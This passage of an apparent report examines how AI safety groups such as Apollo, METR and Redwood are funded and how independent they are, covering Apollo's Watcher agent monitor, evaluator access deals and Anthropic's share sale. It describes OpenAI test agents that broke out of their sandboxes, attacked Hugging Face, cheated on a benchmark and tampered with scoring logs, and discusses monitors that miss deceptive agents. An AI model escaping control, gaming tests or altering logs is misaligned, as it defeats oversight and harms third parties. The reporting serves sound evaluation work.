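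Hobbhahn then argues that safety work needs more money than donors are likely to provide quickly. AI can increasingly design tests, attack models and review what agents have done, so researchers can turn computing power into safety work. He expected that one could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for this in 2026 or 2027, whereas Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo total $3.7 million. He wants donors to fund more work on the larger scale, but guesses that venture investors move faster.

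Hobbhahn sees two problems with leaving profitable safety products to ordinary companies while safety researchers work on whatever the market neglects. He thinks the companies would take years to build the products, because customers don't yet know they need them. He also thinks companies interested only in profit would do it badly. They would lack people who understand the risks, and would tend to wait for customers to complain, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

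Hobbhahn concedes that if what customers want is too far from what reduces extreme risks, building such products is "an actively bad idea". A group that sells safety tests to AI developers might find that developers pay more for capability tests, or for the simulated workplaces that Mechanize sells. The group would have a reason for each step away from safety, such as the extra money it would bring in for safety work. Hobbhahn admits that he worries about fooling himself in this way. He also says theoretical research and most AI policy work should stay in non-profits, and that nobody has yet verified in practice that monitoring passes his test.

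The argument is weakest on what companies can learn from customers. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, the customer notices, complains and helps the monitor's developers fix the problem. But when an agent hides a weakness in some code and the monitor misses it, nobody knows to complain. A company could therefore get much better at catching careless agents and hear only praise while its monitor remained poor at catching deceptive ones. To find out, it would have to build deceptive agents and test the monitor against them, which customers won't ask for. This supports Hobbhahn's view that people who care about extreme risks would build a better monitor, but it also means that nobody can tell from sales whether they have.

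### Objections from readers

One reader who was considering building safety monitors worried that they might just make AI more reliable for business, when companies might otherwise use less of it because they couldn't trust it. Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would probably make AI applications more capable. But he thought they were unlikely to speed up the most advanced AI, because hundreds of people at the leading developers already work on that full time. He also thought that letting other companies write code faster would do very little harm. He wrote that Apollo had considered the question in depth before choosing to build monitors, and had judged the risk low and the benefits high.

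The reader replied that monitors could also make AI developers more profitable and so attract more investment. Hobbhahn's answer had addressed only the speed of research. The reader is surely right about the direction of the effect, since a company that trusts its coding agents will buy more of them. Apollo's own effect is probably tiny, because investors were already putting large sums into AI before it had a product. But Hobbhahn hopes for safety companies worth billions of dollars, and companies that big would noticeably increase AI spending.

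The reader also asked whether a capabilities team at an AI developer with no interest in safety could have built the same thing. By the summer of 2026, developers had built something similar. Anthropic's coding agent had an "auto mode" that allows or blocks the agent's next action, and OpenAI's Codex had auto-review. Agents were going to get monitors anyway, which weakens the worry about speeding up AI and, equally, the claim that the world needed Apollo to make one.

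In his essay, Hobbhahn partly answers this by arguing that outside groups can cover failures the developers miss and have better incentives. Apollo tested Anthropic's auto mode and then, in September, OpenAI's auto-review, where it found vulnerabilities that it is helping to fix. So the developers' own monitors needed outside scrutiny, though Apollo could have provided that as a charity.

Another reader thought Hobbhahn was too strict, because successful start-ups usually change direction at least once. The reader wrote that a founder should build whatever sells and come back to safety a year later with more money and a bigger team. This is reasonable business advice, but it describes what Hobbhahn fears. After a year of building something else, a founder will have employees and investors who joined for that product. Ought and Conjecture both show how hard it is to keep the original research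 going alongside a product.

One commenter questioned the choice of a public benefit corporation. Ordinary companies such as Ben & Jerry's have often put their values before short-term profit, and the commenter had read that investors slightly dislike the benefit form. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no investor in its seed round had seemed to care, and believed the same was true of Theorem Labs. Two companies are a very small sample, but if they are typical, founders give up almost nothing by adopting the status, so it is weak evidence of their commitment. Investors may be indifferent because they expect the legal form to make little difference to how the company behaves.

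### Watcher

Apollo announced its first product, Watcher, on 17 February. Watcher monitors AI coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files with little supervision. It compares each action with what the person asked for. If someone asks an agent to fix a spelling mistake on a website and it starts altering the customer database, Watcher can block the action and explain why. It can also review past sessions to show a security team which problems recur.

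Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced a partnership with Tailscale, a networking company whose software collects records of what a firm's agents do. Apollo was then still looking for partners to help develop Watcher. It later made a version free, and anyone can now install it with one command, according to Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve*. Apollo invites teams that want to run it on their own machines to get in touch.

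Apollo has since described Watcher as "deployed at scale". According to the company's home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month for growing technology firms and multinational companies. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, and coding agents use huge numbers of them because they keep rereading their own work. If one engineer's agents used 100 million tokens a day, a thousand engineers' agents would use 2 trillion in a month of 20 working days. Apollo's figure could therefore come from a fairly small number of customers.

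Apollo hasn't published its revenue, its prices or the names of the companies that use Watcher. Many users may pay nothing. Apollo reported a lot of interest from potential customers in a recruitment post, but it was trying to attract engineers and so had a reason to exaggerate demand. Watcher clearly has users, but it isn't possible to tell whether they could support the company.

The research benefit is uncertain too. Hobbhahn argued that customers would give safety companies real examples of AI misbehaviour, and the reader who worried about monitors agreed that this could be valuable. But the best examples may contain a customer's confidential code. Watcher's free version sends sessions to Apollo's servers for assessment. Large companies can keep everything on their own machines, and many probably want to. Apollo will learn less from those that do, unless they agree to share what they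 find.

### Research since the conversion

Apollo has kept publishing safety research, some of which obviously helps its product. In July it compared how well 16 language models could rate the seriousness of coding agents' mistakes from 1 to 10, and it later published advice on writing instructions for a monitor. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* also lists a research plan from May for turning $10 million to $100 million of spending into extremely good monitors. Competitors and AI developers can use these results without paying Apollo.

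Other work has no obvious customer, and a company that wanted only to sell monitoring software would have little reason to pay for it. One paper found that the kind of training that developers use on commercial models makes the models more inclined to do whatever they think will earn a reward. Another reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour.

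Apollo has also made testing existing models its second priority, behind studying how scheming might arise in future ones (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). The company's reason was that testing today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. Commercial pressure doesn't easily explain the change, because AI developers already pay for tests, while a theory of how scheming develops is much harder to sell.

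Interpretability was half of Apollo's original research plan, but it isn't among the areas in the May update. Five of the eight people Apollo named at its launch, including Sharkey, are no longer on the staff list. Beren Millidge had left by the time of the founding announcement, and others may have left well before the conversion, so these departures aren't good evidence that people left because of the business.

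Apollo's public warnings now also help its sales. On 30 September, Hobbhahn testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI models that deceive people. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he described scheming as a new kind of insider threat. Apollo's policy staff have made the same argument to organisations that use AI, and a company that accepts it has a good reason to buy a monitor.

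Dan Hendrycks was in a similar position when he supported SB 1047, but Gray Swan was still secret when he testified, whereas Apollo had been advertising Watcher for seven months. Hobbhahn had worried publicly about deceptive AI since 2023, long before he had a monitor to sell, so the product is a poor explanation for his views, though it does give him a reason not to change them.

### Why Apollo changed

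There is no public sign that Apollo had run out of grants. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy more than covered the $1.4 million it said it lacked for its first year, though Apollo had estimated that it could usefully spend $7 million to $10 million. Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) still invited donations. After the conversion, donors still paid for part of its policy work and research. Apollo could probably have remained a charity of roughly the same size. Like Conjecture, it wanted to be much bigger, but it had done nearly three years of research before it approached investors.

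In 2023 Apollo said that it would consider becoming a company if charitable funding was short or a suitable product appeared. When it announced the change in January 2026, it mainly gave the second reason, citing growing demand for its research and tests. Hobbhahn added that his view of the incentives had changed since late 2024, when researchers began to see early forms of scheming in real models. Apollo's change of mind is easier to believe because it had named its conditions long before it could gain from meeting them.

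Even a firm indifferent to safety would probably have built most of Watcher. Companies already buy software to control employees' laptops and detect intruders, and Apollo compares Watcher to those products. AI developers have built monitors too. Watcher might stand out for how well it detects agents that lie about their work or try to escape supervision. Apollo says Watcher looks for both, but customers can't easily tell how well it does so without an independent test against rival monitors.

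Apollo's safety research continued at least into the autumn of 2026. The board can refuse profitable but harmful work, though outsiders don't know who controls the board. Hobbhahn has named capability tests and training environments for AI developers as the orders that should worry people. Apollo hasn't reported accepting or refusing any such order.

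## Who pays the outside examiners of AI companies, 2026

Apollo sells evaluations to AI developers. METR, a non-profit that does similar work, takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, while Redwood Research is funded by grants. By late November 2026, OpenAI had let staff from all three work inside the company or had agreed to. Donations can free an evaluator from depending on a developer's fees, but only the developer can supply unreleased models, training records or conversations with engineers.

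| | METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors | Almost certainly the two groups' donors | Apollo's rules allow a fee, but its disclosure terms don't mention one |
| Who grants access | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also supplies computing power |
| Who can hold back information | Anthropic can keep sensitive evidence out of the public version | OpenAI could redact evidence | OpenAI can ask for redactions and refuse to confirm what its staff said |
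| Who can end it | Anthropic, which gives access voluntarily | It ended after six days on site | It ends after four months unless OpenAI extends it |

### METR takes tokens but not fees

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR had not accepted payment from leading AI labs for running evaluations. According to its donation page, METR also can't accept donations from those companies' employees or donations that they direct. Many of these employees are now rich and some care a lot about AI safety, so the ban probably costs METR a good deal of money. The ban doesn't mention outside shareholders, who may own more of these companies than the employees do.

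METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it free access and tokens, and it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If its staff used 20 billion tokens in a year at $5 per million, the gift would be worth $100,000. It would be strange for a developer to charge an evaluator for tokens to test the developer's own model, since the developer would then profit from the inspection. Free tokens for METR's other work are harder to distinguish from a cash donation, though METR could presumably buy those itself if a developer stopped providing them.

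METR also competes with the developers for staff. Barnes said that companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of the training, so METR needs researchers who could otherwise work at those companies. This makes METR expensive for its donors. Some of its staff also have a conflict of interest, because they could later apply for jobs at a company they have examined.

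Donors may also prefer certain results. Someone who gives to METR out of fear of AI might be happier with an alarming report than a reassuring one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some outside evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism. METR's *Why donate?* argues that independent funding helps keep the group's research accurate, but this is a fundraising appeal. METR's published work is better evidence. It found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, which worried many people. It also found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which sceptics could cite. A group trying to please frightened donors would have had little reason to publish the second result.

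### Why access can bind as tightly as a fee

An evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another, but if OpenAI shuts it out, no other company can show it OpenAI's training runs. Donors support METR partly for work that requires access, so losing access could eventually reduce its donations too. Even if a developer makes no threats, an evaluator's staff may, without quite noticing, soften sentences they know will annoy the people they must ask for access to the next model.

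A developer would also hurt itself by cutting off a respected evaluator just after a critical report, because outsiders would assume the worst about its motives and discount the evaluator's earlier, more favourable reports. This deterrent is strongest when the evaluator works with several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any one of them that withdrew would have stood out. A new group with a single client would have much less protection.

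Developers can also influence a report by choosing what it covers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for an outside review. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, under contract to METR, had spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

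Their findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had developed a universal way to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. But OpenAI had set the dates of the incident as 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026), and the investigators mostly kept to that period. They may have had good reason to, since six days is little time to study the behaviour of 1,200 agents. Even so, a developer that sets the dates can keep an awkward earlier event out of a report without requesting any edits.

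Redwood could risk annoying OpenAI because it had a large grant from Coefficient Giving, so its researchers' salaries didn't depend on OpenAI inviting it back, although grants from people with AI shares carry their own conflict of interest. The right to publish probably mattered even more. OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings and advise on improvements. Such an adviser normally reports to its client, which decides what to tell the public. METR and Redwood published their own report, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's.

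METR uses a simple safeguard against companies quietly censoring its reports. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report on the four-company pilot carries a similar statement. Readers still can't see the secret evidence, but a company can't remove the basis for an awkward conclusion unnoticed unless the evaluator is willing to sign a false statement.

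### Apollo's four months inside OpenAI

Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is longer and its terms are more detailed. Under an agreement that OpenAI announced on 16 November, six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they are to assess:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
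3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI will provide Apollo with selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, monitoring records, conversations with researchers and the computing power for independent tests. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge for themselves.

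The rule about conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down an experiment. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it another way, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable basis, since an engineer can be wrong and an evaluator can misunderstand. But it gives OpenAI partial control over evidence that people don't write down. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused to confirm something can't tell whether it was trivial or serious.

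In September, Sam Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the November agreements but thought they fell well short of that promise, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Apollo Research had argued in a post on 1 October that embedded evaluators need persistent, deep access to check four claims that every developer's safety case must make. OpenAI's list of claims looks very similar, so Apollo probably had a large say in the questions. Apollo did not get persistent access, though a four-month pilot could lead to it.

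Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules allow developers to pay for evaluations under contract. Even if OpenAI paid nothing, Apollo would have a commercial reason to want the pilot to go well, because it is now a company with investors, and other developers are looking for evaluators. This doesn't necessarily favour a lenient report, since Apollo's reputation rests on catching models that deceive people and a bland report on OpenAI could damage it. The commercial pressure is more likely to affect how Apollo handles disputes over access, because a company that hopes to be invited back has a reason to limit its complaints.

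### An unwelcome finding about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it in public. In August, Anthropic had issued a 186-page risk report that, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covered the dangers of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Five days later, METR published its review of the report's misalignment section.

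METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the reassurance will weaken as the models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which is awkward for a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

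METR had seen confidential examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could correct the overly favourable impression that the public version alone would have given, but outsiders can't examine the examples to judge whether METR read too much into them.

METR clearly felt free to say that Anthropic's reasoning was poor. It's harder to know what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, which could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales. A critical review that still agrees the risk is low costs Anthropic much less and may even help it, since people are more likely to believe an evaluator that sometimes complains. Refusing fees probably made it easier for METR to be blunt, but a paid evaluator with a firm right to publish might have written the same thing. One case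 isn't enough to separate the effect of refusing fees from the effect of having a right to publish.

Earlier, in May, METR (2026) published both the original and the updated version of its review of Anthropic's argument about the risk from automated AI research, with an appendix on how its judgement had changed. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report as well, and promised another review if the revisions materially affected its opinions. Evaluators often need to correct mistakes after talking to a company, and publishing both versions helps readers distinguish those corrections from concessions to the company.

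### Why auditors go easy on the companies that pay them

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. This tends to produce lenient audits, even if every auditor believes in its own standards. Suppose ten firms check AI companies' safety controls, and three of them are strict about doubtful cases. The strict firms' clients get more bad reports, and each year a few switch to a more lenient firm. After several years, the strict firms have shrunk and the lenient ones have trained most of the profession. An auditor that also hopes to sell the client software or advice has even more to lose from giving a bad report.

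Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system with 473 plants. For 233 plants chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers later repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

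Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants responded by polluting less. The results fit the idea that auditors already knew how to measure pollution properly but had little reason to do so. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much central payment would have achieved alone.

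AI safety would be harder to audit this way. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with the limit. No comparable instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer, so a second evaluator who disagreed with the first might simply have a different opinion. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An honest auditor with outdated tests could still miss a dangerous model. Gujarat's plants also answered to a regulator that could punish them, which was much of the reason a truthful audit mattered.

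### Six companies and a December deadline

Demand for outside auditors grew sharply in the autumn. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They agreed that companies developing the most advanced models should monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work. They also agreed that a committee of independent directors should oversee these measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it created no new regulatory requirements.

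The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for the controls. The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

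The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There are also no clear penalties for missing the dates, and the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review that begins in the summer.

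Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so strict entry requirements would probably bring it business. But she is right about the gap, which means almost anyone could be eligible. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a friendly one, and both could say they had kept the same promise. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

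Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen evaluators before the White House set the dates. Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research group Transluce, and presented these as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Google and Meta have at least had some practice from taking part in METR's pilot, which didn't include Nvidia or SpaceX.

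The accord leaves independence rules to the companies and their evaluators. Under Anthropic's rule, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a sensible start, but the company under examination decides who passes. The ban on owning shares also doesn't cover cases where a developer owns part of an evaluator, as Anthropic does with Goodfire. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a bad report on a leading developer could be inconvenient for that work.

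Desai is particularly wary of evaluators who review controls they helped design. Apollo may come close to doing this. It has been helping to fix OpenAI's auto-review monitor, and in its pilot it will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion. If OpenAI relies on auto-review internally, Apollo will be evaluating some of its own fixes.

### Which remedies would help?

Pooled fees would prevent a company from rewarding or punishing its own auditor. If each of the six signatories paid $5 million a year into a fund, the fund would have $30 million a year for audits, and a company that disliked its report would still owe the same amount. Desai worries that expensive audits would shut out small developers, but a levy based on revenue could keep their costs down. If the companies ran the fund through their industry group, however, they might jointly choose a lenient auditor instead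 of each looking for one.

Having a third party assign the auditors would address this more directly, because strict firms would no longer lose business to lenient ones. But there are few experienced evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a biosecurity group can't replace a team that studies deceptive models, so a lottery would have only two or three candidates in each speciality. Evaluators also need months to learn a company's systems, which is a reason to make each assignment last several years. The government is the obvious body to make the assignments, but critics of effective altruism could press it to exclude METR or Apollo, and the companies might then get auditors who are more politically acceptable but know much less about what to look for.

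Barring examiners from selling other services to the companies they examine would be the easiest reform to introduce. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule would hardly affect METR. Apollo would have to choose between evaluating OpenAI and selling it monitoring software, and Goodfire could not monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs while acting as OpenAI's independent assessor. The people who find a flaw often know best how to fix it, and the ban would stop them from selling that help. It would also leave the original problem in place, since companies audited under the American law still pay their auditors and can replace them.

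Having a third party assign paid auditors to companies would probably do the most to prevent leniency. None of the three remedies deals with the main pressure on evaluators such as METR, which take no fees, because a pool can pay for researchers but can't give them access to a company's training logs. These evaluators need access that a developer can't withdraw when it dislikes a finding. Any of the six companies could offer that without waiting for a law, by signing a two- or three-year agreement that it may cancel only for a security breach.

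## Anthropic's share sale and the money behind safety groups, 2026

METR takes no fees from AI developers and Redwood is funded by grants. Groups like these depend on their donors' wealth, which is increasingly held in AI companies. If those companies' shares fall, the donors have less to give, and the groups may have to lay off staff even though they never had customers. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 put a public price on its shares, the largest new source of this wealth.

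Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). It raised another $26 billion in a private sale (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, which is roughly $120.

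### From shares to safety groups

Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised shares to charity in several ways. The values below use the offer price. Those for the staff pledges and the company's match are TechCrunch estimates, made at about $95 a share and scaled down to the offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 | When charities might get money | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | Anthropic owns the fund and has yet to publish details of its governance |
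| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Donor-advised funds have no deadline for paying out |
| Company match for staff pledges | $46 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | As above |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | The founders can change their minds |

Anthropic put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price. The board could first do this at $124.50 a share, about $4 above the price on 4 December.

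About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation programme. The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, charities should eventually get 4,000, worth $332,000 at the offer price. Staff can give through a donor-advised fund, which gives them a tax deduction when they put the shares in and lets them recommend grants whenever they like.

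The seven founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and have pledged to give away 80% of them. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledged shares at nearly $80 billion, based on the last private price. By the listing, they were worth $112 billion because the share price had risen.

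Anthropic money can also reach safety groups through the company's early backers. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Their spokesperson didn't name the non-profit. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Safety groups already apply to both funders, so this money can reach them much more directly than an employee's first donation.

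Much of the new money will go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has promised $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first grants went to groups such as a food bank and a homeless shelter. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours global health as well as AI safety, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Charities for animals and for very poor households are also preparing for donations.

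### Forty billion dollars a year, on conditions

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He gave the estimate in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), and compared it to four or five extra Gates Foundations. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so the new money would raise the total by 6% or 7%. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had used the valuations of the leading AI firms to estimate a similar figure, at least $37 billion a year.

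As TNW points out, Berger's projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, and only Anthropic had done so by late November. The money also has to get from an account to a charity that can use it. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduced a July debate, warned that donations would arrive faster than anyone could absorb them.

Even a small share of this money would change AI safety completely. Two percent of $40 billion is $800 million a year, more than four times what some of the field's largest grantmakers now give. If the money comes, new groups will find it harder to say that a shortage of grants forced them to become companies. But it won't help a group that runs out of money this winter, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

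TNW concludes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that funding for this scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of the companies being examined. This is more accurate as a forecast than as a description of funding so far. Redwood's $36.6 million grant came from a foundation that has relied mostly on Facebook money. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, its most ever (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), before anyone could sell Anthropic shares on the stock market.

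### What the share price does to a grant budget

Suppose a donor gives 10 million Anthropic shares to a foundation. The foundation keeps the shares, spends a tenth of their value each year, and funds safety groups that cost $5 million a year each.

| Share price | Value of the gift | Yearly budget | Groups it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120.35 (45% above the offer) | $1.2 billion | $120 million | 24 |
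| $83 (the offer price) | $830 million | $83 million | 16 |
| $45.65 (45% below the offer) | $457 million | $46 million | 9 |

If the foundation makes its promises at the highest price and the shares then fall to the lowest, it must stop funding 15 of its 24 groups. Keeping all 24 for another year would take more than a quarter of what it has left. Such a fall is quite possible. Meta's shares lost more than 60% in 2022, and the gift in this example would have lost $239 million between Anthropic's first trade and the close of its third day of trading.

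A safety group that loses a donor because Anthropic's shares have fallen has fewer alternatives than a business that loses a customer, since the same fall makes Anthropic's founders, staff and early backers poorer all at once. Investors in safety start-ups may well become more cautious too.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A government ban on using AI this way would probably cut the share price sharply, so a campaign group that won such a ban would shrink its own donors' fortunes. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone should gladly accept that loss, but a foundation's trustees, with 24 groups to fund, have a reason to prefer milder rules.

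The foundation could avoid most of this by selling the shares when it gets them and buying a mix of other investments. It would then miss any further rise, as FTX's estate did. Tallinn's argument for holding AI shares may be correct if there is a boom, but safety groups also have to pay salaries in a slump.

### The founders can give away shares and keep control

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but all the other shareholders together can't outvote the founders on these matters.

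Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control ends if their number at the company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

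The special share has no financial value, so a founder can give away 80% of his ordinary shares without losing any control. At the offer price, his holding would fall from about $20 billion to $4 billion. This would have the benefit of leaving him with less money at stake when he decided whether to delay a dangerous model. But the charities that received his shares would have more at stake and almost no say, because a gift of 10 million shares carries well under a tenth of 1% of the votes.

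This weakens one of the old arguments for being both a donor and an investor. In 2021 a sympathetic shareholder could at least hope the founders would listen. Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. A foundation that receives shares in 2027 will depend on Anthropic's success without comparable access.

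### The split with former allies

Williams argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies to stop them, and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants humanists to lead instead. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects to the new power of effective altruists on Anthropic's staff, some of whom have become extremely rich from the listing.

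But many people in AI safety oppose Anthropic. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic answered that it wants to show a careful company can succeed, so that its rivals will compete on safety too.

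Moskovitz has also said publicly that Anthropic, and AI in general, is moving too fast for society to control. He had far more money in the company than most of its critics, so a large stake doesn't always stop an investor from criticising Anthropic. But a billionaire can do so at less risk than a group with six months of funding left.

### From the funder to the company

People, as well as money, move between funders and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it took a seat on OpenAI's board, now works at Anthropic. He argues that if Anthropic slowed down alone, rivals who don't believe in the risks would just be pleased. Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research on its main assumptions about AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help write the description of how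 Claude should think and behave.

Carlsmith thought he was unusually well suited to this work. He conceded that most of the danger may come from models that ignore their instructions, but said a model could also cause a catastrophe by following flawed ones. He judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can do things that outsiders can't, such as publishing evidence of frightening behaviour in its own models. He also wanted to see whether his ideas about alignment would work in practice.

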